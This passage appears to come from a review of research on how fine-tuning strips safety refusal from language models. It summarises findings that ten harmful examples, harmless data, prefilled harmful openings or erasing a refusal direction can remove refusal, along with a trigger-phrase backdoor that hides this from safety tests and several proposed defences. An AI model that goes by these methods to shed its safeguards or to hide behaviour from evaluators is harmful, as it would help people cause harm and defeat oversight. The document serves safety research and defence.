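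The experiments by Guo and colleagues also test whether other abilities depend on refusal. Fine-tuning one version of Llama on 5,000 harmless examples eliminated most of its refusals and lowered its score on a broad knowledge exam from 66.5% to 30.6%. Fifty safety examples restored refusal, but the exam score rose only to 32.7%. If losing refusal had caused the drop in the exam score, restoring refusal should have reversed it.

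#### Uncovered or taught again

Ten examples are far too few to teach a model what counts as harmful, so the recovered models must have kept their ability to recognise harm. But base models can also recognise harm, and modern ones can write refusals. The ten examples may therefore have uncovered the old refusal mechanism or built a new connection between those two abilities.

Guo and colleagues present several results as evidence that refusal survived inside their fine-tuned models. Starting each answer with an apology cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, without any change to the weights. In the second version, the signal for refusal words still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliant words grew larger. Copying the last layer's activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 97%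 of the lead that refusal words originally had over compliant ones.

These results are suggestive, but a new connection could explain most of them. A base model would probably also continue an apology with a refusal. The last layer's activations largely determine the next word, so copying them is close to copying the answer.

#### The missing control

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues trained the base model on the same ten examples as a control. If the base model refused far less than 99% of harmful requests after that training, the recovered assistant must have kept something from post-training.

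What remains might only be the habit of answering in a chat format. A fairer control would therefore have the same pretraining and assistant training, but without any refusals in the data. Researchers could build one by repeating Olmo 3's post-training without the safety prompts. This control should also go through the obedience training before it receives the ten refusals.

Even if the control learned to refuse just as quickly, the old mechanism might have survived. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the lowest-level rules returned slowly even though the representations were intact, and a suppressed refusal mechanism might also recover no faster than a new one forms.

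Both models also need testing on harmless requests, because a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on AdvBench. This may have happened in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where one of the ten refused requests was a harmless question about how to evict a tenant legally. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes two experiments in which training on refusals brought the attack success rate to zero, but neither model had learned to refuse selectively. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), training on 256 safety examples with plain refusals cut Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with AdvBench requests to 3%, but the model then answered only 48% of a set of harmless requests that sound alarming.

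*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) comes closest to the missing control. Its researchers trained base models, including Gemma 2 9B, on 1,000 ordinary answers without the requests that prompted them, mixed with 100, 200 or 500 refusals. They then tested whether the models refused unsafe requests and harmless ones with similar wording. But their smallest set contained ten times as many refusals as Zheng and colleagues used, so the study can't show what ten refusals would do.

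Another approach would be to restore refusal without training on refusals. Jain and colleagues revived counting by deleting a few neurons. If a search found a few neurons whose deletion made the obedient Llama refuse harmful requests again, and the same search failed in a control that had never learned to refuse, the old mechanism must have survived. Survival seems likelier after only ten steps of fine-tuning, because representations lasted much longer than behaviour in the small models, but it is much less certain after thousands of steps.

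## Fine-tuning released models: what is lost and what remains

Released models are harder to inspect than small models trained from scratch, but they have real abilities, so researchers can measure how much refusal and how much ability each model loses under further training. The early studies focused on refusal.

### How little training it takes

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two assistants that were then widely used, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta had released Llama's weights, but for GPT-3.5 the researchers had to upload their data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a customised copy without revealing the weights. They gave the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share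 of answers that received the worst rating.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates vary because each dataset came with different background instructions. Training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents, though its developer had spent heavily on safety training. The harmless datasets did less damage, but they matter more to ordinary users, who may weaken refusal without realising it.

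In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief on the same experiments, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out that the models also complied with kinds of request not included in the ten examples. They infer that fine-tuning mostly reveals behaviour that was already there. This inference is sound for the abilities that harmful requests call on, since ten examples can't teach a model to write malware, but other abilities could have suffered.

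A model can also keep refusing in some contexts after fine-tuning teaches it to comply in others. Qi and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to answer harmful requests only if they contained a trigger phrase. The share of its answers that got the worst rating was 4.2% without the phrase and 63.3% with it. A safety test that lacked the phrase would have missed most of the change.

Fine-tuning on the harmless datasets weakened refusal unevenly. In both models, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected. This counts slightly against the idea that refusal works like a single switch, although the models may have been closer to complying with those requests before fine-tuning.

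### Newer models and harmless data

Newer models do not seem sturdier. Guo and colleagues used the same 330 requests, now a standard test called HEx-PHI. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.2% to 75.4%, and that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand did not reliably help.

These increases are much larger than the one Alpaca caused in Llama 2, but Guo and colleagues went over their examples several times and changed the weights more at each step. Qi and colleagues had found in 2023 that larger steps generally did more harm to refusal, so the larger increases don't show that the newer models are more fragile.

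One explanation for the damage is that a few unusual examples in a harmless dataset push the weights in directions that conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least. For the ordinary Llama assistant, the attack success rate was still 52.7% with one selection method and 66.7% with another, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Avoiding conflict usually lowered the success rate, but not nearly enough to protect refusal.

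Guo and colleagues also asked whether refusal is more fragile than other things a model learns late. They trained the models on science questions, then on the same kind of harmless examples. Llama's science score fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller change than the loss of refusal. However, Llama had scored 92.6% before the science training, so the skill was hardly new. A test on news articles is more informative, because training raised Qwen's score from 32.1 to 39.4 and the harmless examples lowered it only to 37.9. This result covers one skill in one model, but it suggests that late learning alone does not make a skill as fragile as refusal.

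*TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026), the largest comparison, tests nine ways of tampering with 21 open models, including some with defences against tampering. It searches for effective settings for every combination of model and method, which matters because a defence may hold under one setting and fail under another. Defences added during safety training largely failed. The most damaging method was typically fine-tuning combined with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal.

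### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal is easy to shift because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

To measure this, they took harmful requests with harmful answers and fed them to an assistant and its base model. At each position in the answer, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ:

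divergence at position k = sum over all tokens of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

Given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, the assistant assigns probability P to a token and the base model assigns it probability Q. If P and Q are equal for every token, the divergence is zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two continuations are possible, refusal and compliance. At the first position, the probability of refusal is 98% for the assistant and 20% for the base model. The divergence is 0.98 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.20) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 ÷ 0.80), or about 1.48. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the probability of refusal is 10% for the assistant and 5% for the base model, and the divergence is only about 0.02.

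Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B both showed this pattern, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later on. Safety training can work while changing so little because the base model can already finish a refusal. Llama's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests. The rate fell to 16.4% when Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". In Gemma's base model, the same openings cut the rate from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0%, respectively.

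A base model with no safety training therefore responds to an opening apology much as Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned models did, so those models' recovery doesn't show that anything from safety training remained.

When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

#### Why this makes refusal cheap to shift

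The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest of the answer, given that opening)

In a shallow model, safety training lowers the probability that a harmful response begins, but not the probability that it continues once begun. If the opening has a probability of 1% and the rest, given that opening, has 90%, the full response has a probability of 0.9%. Fine-tuning that raises the first probability to 80% and leaves the second unchanged raises the full response's probability to 72%. If safety training had also lowered the second probability to 5%, the same fine-tuning would raise the full response's probability to only 4%.

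Fine-tuning on harmful answers also changes the model's predictions most at the start of an answer, because that is where they differ most from the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four weight updates and to 87.9% after six.

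They then tested whether holding the opening in place would preserve refusal. In their modified training, each token's pull on the weights shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the original assistant:

pull = 2 ÷ (1 + (new probability ÷ original probability)^β)

β controls how quickly the pull shrinks as a token's probability rises. If the probability has tripled, the pull falls from 1 to 0.2 when β is 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, but only to about 0.95 when β is 0.1, the value for all later tokens.

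After training on harmful examples, the attack success rate in Llama was 4.6% with this constraint and 88.9% without it. In Gemma, the rates were 1.9% with it and 81.6% without it. The constraint also made training on harmless data safer. Learning to summarise conversations raised Llama's rate to 23.4% without the constraint and 3.2% with it, and the two versions summarised almost equally well. Mathematics training was less effective under the constraint in Llama (37.4% against 41.7%) but not in Gemma.

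This is good causal evidence that refusal is lost mainly through the first few tokens. It works as a defence only if whoever trains the model chooses to apply it. A company that sells fine-tuning could do so, but someone who has the weights and wants to remove refusal would not.

#### Deeper refusal is not permanent refusal

If fine-tuning removed refusals only because safety training is shallow, affecting mainly the first few tokens of an answer, then a model that can resume refusing partway through an answer should be hard to fine-tune out of refusing. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. After this training, supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer led the model to produce harmful content only 2.8% of the time, and supplying 40 tokens did so only 4.5% of the time.

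The model's other abilities hardly changed. Its score went from 46.3% to 46.6% on a broad knowledge exam and from 25.5% to 25.2% on school mathematics. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened its refusals slightly less than before, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. Training can therefore extend refusal much further into an answer without making it permanent or necessary for the model's other skills.

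### The tendency to continue

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why safety training concentrates on the opening of a response. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far. Once a text has taken a direction, they tend to keep to it, which Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency. They formally define a base model as having this property if, for any small positive number ε, there is a position after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

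Suppose safety training includes the refusal "I cannot help with that request". After a harmful request, the base model finds "I cannot" unlikely, so training has a large error to correct. Once the text reads "I cannot help with", the model already expects something like the remaining words, and there is little left to correct. Lyu and colleagues prove a limit on the gradient, which is how strongly a small change in the weights can alter the model's predictions at these late positions:

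size of the gradient < C × √(2ε)

Here C is an upper bound on how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores for each token. If the model gives every late token a probability above 98%, then ε is 0.02 and the limit is 0.2 × C.

Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off well below 1. They argue, reasonably, that a probability of about 0.5 is already high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible. But when ε is 0.5, the limit is C itself, which is too loose to rule anything out. The measurements therefore support the general idea, but the proof applies to an idealised model.

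Qi and colleagues had instead attributed the shallowness to the training data. People do not naturally write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training almost never penalises what would follow one. Both explanations may be correct, and either would lead to the same shallow result.

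The accounts differ on whether the beginning of an answer matters more than the rest. If models simply continue whatever has started, a harmful passage should lead to more harmful content wherever it appears. Lyu and colleagues inserted short harmful passages partway through answers that had opened with a proper refusal, then let the models continue. Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B produced harmful content more than 75% of the time.

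They also gave Llama 2 Chat three kinds of extra safety training and tested each version with harmful passages of 25 tokens. The table shows attack success rates.

| Extra training | Passage at the start of the answer | Passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| Refusals that follow a harmful opening | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| Refusals that follow a harmful passage inserted at a weak point | 6.5% | 2.7% |

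Training against harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues had proposed, also helped against passages inside a refusal, but much less. With 100-token passages, the rate inside a refusal was 34.3% for that version and 5.9% for the version trained with inserted passages. The number of tokens that safety training affects is therefore not a complete measure of how robust refusal is. These tests change answers rather than weights, so they don't show whether the most robust version would keep refusing for longer under fine-tuning.

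On either account, refusal uses the base model's ability to continue a text, which harmful answers use too.

### Early words and late layers

The divergence that Qi and colleagues measured shows where in the text safety training has its effect, but not which layers produce it. A model computes every token, including the first, by passing activations through all its layers. An effect limited to the first few tokens, such as the choice between "I cannot" and "Sure", might therefore still involve the entire network. Conversely, a rule in the last layer could affect every token of a long answer.

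Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harm intact but disrupts the last layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal. Part of their evidence is sharpness, a measure of how strongly small changes to a set of weights affect the probability of a given answer. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold in an MLP matrix in the last layer, compared with about 1.2-fold for answers to science questions.

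That increase may be a result of the loss of refusal rather than its cause. Sharpness depends on the gradient, which is small when a model already gives the answer a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls. A model that has stopped refusing will therefore tend to show higher sharpness for refusals, whatever caused the change. This can't fully explain the result, because sharpness continued to fall in the middle layers, so the last layer seems to differ from them in some other way.

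Other experiments suggest that refusal also depends on earlier layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught refusal by changing only middle layers, and Zheng and colleagues largely preserved it during obedience training by freezing the six lowest layers. Fine-tuning may therefore damage refusal in earlier layers than those where the failure appears. Researchers have much better evidence that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a response than that it depends mainly on the network's last layers.

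### Knowledge and skill after refusal is gone

The most direct test of whether safety is detachable is to remove refusal from models of many sizes and measure what they can still do. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues did this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), using Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusal by fine-tuning or by Arditi and colleagues' method of erasing the refusal direction, and took three measurements before and after.

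Dombrowski and colleagues first measured hazardous knowledge, using multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. These questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security but are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. As a precaution, they counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, even if it would otherwise have refused. They also measured compliance with openly dangerous requests and the quality of answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

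On the biology questions, accuracy rose with size from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest. Removing refusal did not significantly change accuracy. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95%. The main exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which complied fairly often even before refusal was removed.

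Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two figures to estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability":

effective capability = accuracy × compliance rate

A model that answers 85% of the questions correctly but complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.04. At 95% compliance, the same model would score 0.81, and a small model with 55% accuracy would score 0.52. The original models mostly scored below 0.05 at every size, while the altered models' scores grew with size, so the difference, which the paper calls the safety gap, was widest in the largest models. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

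Fine-tuning typically lowered answer quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, but erasing the refusal direction hardly affected it, so answering trivia well does not seem to need refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data also lowered quality, which suggests that the training itself caused the loss. Larger models lost less quality from fine-tuning, but they should have lost more if their abilities were more closely tied to refusal.

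This is strong evidence that refusal can be removed from these two model families without losing factual knowledge or simple question answering. It is weaker evidence about harder skills, because answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than carrying out a long task, and the erasure experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues found losses in reasoning models. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that their product may overestimate danger, because a model could know the answers to harmless questions and still be worse at answering dangerous ones. For the largest Llama model, they could test only fine-tuning, and only on a compressed copy. None of the models had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

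### When a broken answer counts as unsafe

A high attack success rate is evidence of surviving ability only if the answers make sense. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that the answers may not. They used LoRA to fine-tune four Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks, and checked after each pass through the data how well the models had learned the task. They also gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests.

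One task consisted of school science questions answered with a single letter. After learning it, some models also answered unsafe requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying content as safe or unsafe, marked many of these replies as unsafe. Qwen 3 8B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, although a reply such as "C" contains no harmful information. To catch such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model and is usually high for incoherent answers.

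On tasks with longer answers, safety often held up. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 5.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 6.9% after mathematics training, and 3.6% after training on science problems with written reasoning. Qwen 3 4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after mathematics training. Safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues could not explain. A study that stopped early would therefore have found more damage than one that trained the model until it was good at its task.

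Whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model less safe also depended on the test. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of requests. A judge scoring compliance generally gave higher rates than one scoring harm, because a model can answer an unsafe request without giving dangerous help.

These problems are relevant to the results for newer models, because when Guo and colleagues did harmless fine-tuning, it lowered knowledge as well as refusal. The table shows their results for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B assistant. Guessing on the knowledge exam would score 25%.

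| Harmless fine-tuning | Attack success rate | Knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

After all its weights were trained on 5,000 examples, the model did barely better than guessing. Its attack success rate of 71.2% is hard to interpret because a judge may have counted confused answers as harmful. On its own, this result might look like evidence that knowledge depends on safety behaviours.

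The LoRA results count against that reading. Training on 5,000 examples raised the attack success rate to 44.8% but lowered the exam score by only 3.3 points. In a version of Llama with extra safety training, the same procedure raised the rate from 0% to 58.8% and lowered the exam score by 1.9 points. Llama can therefore lose much of its tendency to refuse while keeping nearly all of the knowledge that this exam tests. The larger drops in exam score came from changing all the weights.

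Refusal and new skills might still compete for the same weights during fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method that corrects the weight changes from fine-tuning when they stray too far from the directions in which post-training changed the base model, by moving them back towards those directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the safest version after mathematics training gave harmful answers to 2.5% of requests, compared with 6.9% for ordinary LoRA, but its mathematics score was 49.7% instead of 68.5%. Other settings kept almost all of the mathematics performance (67.8%) and most of the safety (3.2% harmful answers). In Qwen 3 4B, the safest version did better than ordinary LoRA on both measures, with 6.6% harmful answers against 8.5% and a mathematics score of 78.1% against 72.8%. Protecting refusal can therefore interfere with learning mathematics, but evidently this is not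 inevitable.

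## Whether what is learned last is lost first

Models learn refusal late in training and lose it easily. If they lose it easily because they learn it late, a behaviour unrelated to safety but taught at the same stage should be just as fragile. It isn't obvious that learning a behaviour late should make it fragile, because in ordinary catastrophic forgetting a new task displaces older ones, so the most recent skill should be the best preserved. But early skills may support so many later ones that training keeps reinforcing them.

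### How early skills form

Continuing a repeated pattern is a well-studied skill that models learn early in training. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, a model should predict "Lovelace". Two attention heads in different layers do this together. The head in the earlier layer adds to each word's activations a record of the word before it, so the activations for "Lovelace" record that it followed "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the head in the later layer, called an induction head, finds the word recorded as following "Ada" and copies it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads appear abruptly early in pretraining, and that models become much better at using earlier context over the same short period.

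Early training can also limit what a network learns afterwards. Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred pictures, then switched to sharp ones. Networks that switched early recovered, but those that switched late never reached normal accuracy. The researchers compared this to critical periods in animal development, when poor eyesight does permanent harm. This shows that early training has lasting effects, but it does not show that a network forgets what it learned late sooner than what it learned early.

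Fine-tuning seems to build on circuits learned earlier more than it replaces them. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for several simple tasks through pretraining and found that the attention heads involved could change while the overall method stayed the same. Prakash and colleagues (2024) compared a Llama model with fine-tuned versions of it and found that all the models used essentially the same circuit to track which object was in which box, and that the circuit worked better after fine-tuning.

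*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports more turnover in a small Qwen assistant trained on science questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the circuit of attention heads used to answer the questions still included 59.0% of the original heads, compared with 72.5% after reinforcement learning. But the original circuit had 297 heads, about half of all the heads in the model, and the circuit after supervised fine-tuning had about 265. Choosing 265 heads at random would have included about 46% of the original circuit, so 59.0% is only slightly better than chance. Some of the turnover may therefore come from the method used to find the heads, which could also pick different ones if run twice on an unchanged model.

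### The order of learning and forgetting

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, looked for a link between the order in which a model learns examples and the order in which it forgets them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two-choice questions with correct answers, then on the same questions with random answers, and finally on the correct answers again. Within a task, the questions the model learned first tended to be the ones it forgot last, but the correlation was modest. They measured the order of learning during the final stage, so part of the correlation may arise because questions the model had only just forgotten were quick to relearn.

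Differences between tasks were much larger. Zhang and colleagues put 21 tasks through the same procedure, mostly with up to 1,000 examples each. Training on random answers made the model forget how to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but hardly affected its answers to new science questions. Even when the random answers were to science questions, the training harmed the model's judgement of sentences more than its science. The model may have learned more science than logic in pretraining, so the tasks may not have been equally new to it. Still, the model lost some skills much more easily than others, even though it had just had the same amount of fine-tuning on each.

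*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) tracked individual safety examples through harmful fine-tuning and found that models consistently forgot certain ones, whatever the proportion of harmful data. All the examples came from the same stage of training, so differences between stages can't explain why models forgot those in particular.

#### Rules before exceptions

Refusal resembles an exception to a general rule, because an assistant learns to help with requests except harmful ones. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how the order of training affects the learning of rules and exceptions. They asked 207 people to sort pictures of insects into two categories. A single feature predicted the correct category for six of the eight insects, and the other two were exceptions. The proportion of exceptions rose during training for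 one group, fell for another and stayed constant for a third.

In the final test, 65% of the people who saw the exceptions late followed both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 44% of those who saw the constant mixture and 19% of those who saw the exceptions early. Small neural networks trained on the same sequences also did best when the exceptions came late and worst when they came early.

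Rubruck and colleagues then gave the networks 48 more trials with the constant mixture. This erased the drop of about 13 percentage points in accuracy on the exceptions caused by meeting them early, but 4 points of the roughly 6-point gain from meeting them late remained. The harm therefore came from a lack of recent practice, while part of the benefit came from learning the rule first.

Fine-tuning an assistant only on harmless requests is like removing the exceptions from training. If the comparison holds, refusal should fade during such fine-tuning and return after a little mixed practice, as it did in the restoration experiments of Zheng and colleagues and Guo and colleagues. In the insect experiment, the exceptions survived best when they were learned last, so it gives no evidence that skills learned last disappear first.

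#### Competition for the same outputs

How much a network forgets also depends on whether its tasks compete. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained small image classifiers on two tasks in both orders. The damage to the first task almost exactly matched the difference between the two orders, but Kwapong points out that this is close to true by construction.

How much a model forgets depends partly on whether the old and new tasks share outputs. On handwritten digits, accuracy on the old task fell by an average of 1.3 points when each task had its own outputs, and by 35.0 points when the tasks shared the same two outputs. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) similarly found that forgetting is worst when tasks use the same features in conflicting ways. Refusing and complying compete for the first few words of an answer, so refusal may be more vulnerable to forgetting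 than a skill with its own format, regardless of when the model learned it.

These findings apply only loosely to whole training stages. Examples within a task share a format, a purpose and a learning rate, while pretraining and safety training differ in all three. Pretraining is also far larger, so if a model loses refusal before grammar, the cause could just as easily be the amount of training as the order.

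### Safety after later training

Developers and their customers often train a model further after it has learned to refuse. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models trained without safety data were less safe than the models they started from. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) treats this loss as catastrophic forgetting. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes earlier work on the reverse effect, a "safety tax", in which restoring safety to a reasoning model makes it worse at reasoning.

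Later training doesn't always have this effect. Olmo 3's Instruct branch was nearly as safe after reinforcement learning as after supervised fine-tuning, though the safety prompts in the preference training between those stages may have helped.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measured how fine-tuning affected refusal and other skills. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry questions, calling software tools, or US bar exam questions. They chose training settings that balanced learning the new skill against keeping the old ones. The table shows percentage scores, where higher is better.

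| Skill tested | Before | After chemistry | After tool use | After bar exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 71.8 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics | 72.3 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 52.9 |
| Programming | 60.1 | 65.9 | 58.5 | 45.4 |
| Following precise instructions | 73.3 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 50.4 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 77.2 | 75.1 | 73.8 | 65.2 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 21.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 10.7 |

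Tool training lowered the refusal score by 3.4 points and the mathematics score by 2.9. Bar exam training lowered refusal by 12 points, mathematics by 19 and instruction following by 23. Instruction following is the most useful comparison because it is a harmless skill that assistants learn largely in post-training. It was more fragile than refusal in all three cases. Resistance to jailbreaks was already weak, and bar exam training halved it.

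However, the scales are not equivalent. The refusal test also includes harmless requests that a model should answer, so a model that never refused would probably still score well above zero. A 12-point drop on that test could therefore mean that the model lost a larger share of its ability to refuse than it lost of its mathematical ability in a 19-point drop. The developers also used unknown and surely unequal amounts of data to teach these skills.

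The general knowledge score hardly changed, but that test was multiple-choice. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require written answers, but by only 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests. Studies that compare refusal with multiple-choice knowledge, such as the one by Dombrowski and colleagues, may therefore make refusal look unusually fragile. A fairer comparison would use another skill that requires the model to write.

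### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Developers now do much of their late training by reinforcement learning, which may disturb earlier skills less. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen assistants on one skill and measured the average change in their scores on other tests, including two of safety. When Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer general knowledge questions by supervised fine-tuning, it gained 11.1 points on those questions and lost an average of 38.5 on the other tests. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 points and its average score on the other tests did not fall.

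Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model learns from its own answers. In their supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated a larger model's answers, while in reinforcement learning it learned from answers it had just written. Their experiments support this explanation. Dropping the penalty for drifting away from the original model made little difference in most cases, and a simpler form of reinforcement learning also caused little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data.

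They illustrate the idea with the same divergence that Qi and colleagues used to compare an assistant with its base model. The two methods minimise it in opposite directions:

supervised fine-tuning: sum over all answers of target × ln(target ÷ model)

reinforcement learning: sum over all answers of model × ln(model ÷ target)

Here "target" and "model" are the probabilities that the ideal model and the current model give to an answer. The supervised version penalises the current model for missing any answer the ideal model would give, while the reinforcement version penalises it for giving answers the ideal model wouldn't. In a simulation where the model's answers formed a single cluster, reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old cluster (0.70) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.64). When the model had separate clusters for old and new answers, supervised fine-tuning lost 0.12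 of the old one and reinforcement learning left it largely intact. An assistant that handles many kinds of task is probably closer to the second case.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a related explanation. In its simple mathematical model, training on example answers causes forgetting even when the answers are correct, because learning their style also changes decisions learned earlier.

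But the advantage of reinforcement learning may depend heavily on training settings. Joshi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with a smaller learning rate and fewer examples per update.

| Method | Gain on general knowledge | Average change on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, high learning rate, 128 examples per update | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Supervised, low learning rate, 16 examples per update | +12.1 | +0.6 |
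| Reinforcement learning | +12.0 | −1.2 |

With gentler settings, including a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning on both measures. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model learned too little. The smaller batches may explain the different result, since they allow more updates on the same data. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, reinforcement learning still did better, gaining 8.7 points and losing 0.1, while the gentler supervised version gained 6.2 and lost 2.7.

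Researchers also disagree about what predicts forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) found that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers on the new task diverge from the original model's. Chen and colleagues report that this did not always hold in their experiments. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced the larger divergence on older tasks but less forgetting in the small Qwen model they studied.

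These results mean that the damage later training does to refusal depends on how that training is done, not just on the order of stages. The averages don't show whether refusal benefits as much as other skills.

### Remedies from continual learning

Continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without losing old ones, has produced several remedies that researchers now apply to safety. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight mattered for an old task, then penalises changes to the important ones:

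penalty = sum over all weights of importance × (new value − old value)²

If one weight has an importance of 10 and another 0.1, the same change costs 100 times as much in the first.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested EWC and other remedies on three assistants. They fine-tuned each one on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Their own method first drops training examples with an unusually high or low error, then keeps the 20% of each batch that would change the weights by an amount closest to the median. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four stages.

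| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Perpendicular weight changes for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with a moderate push | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

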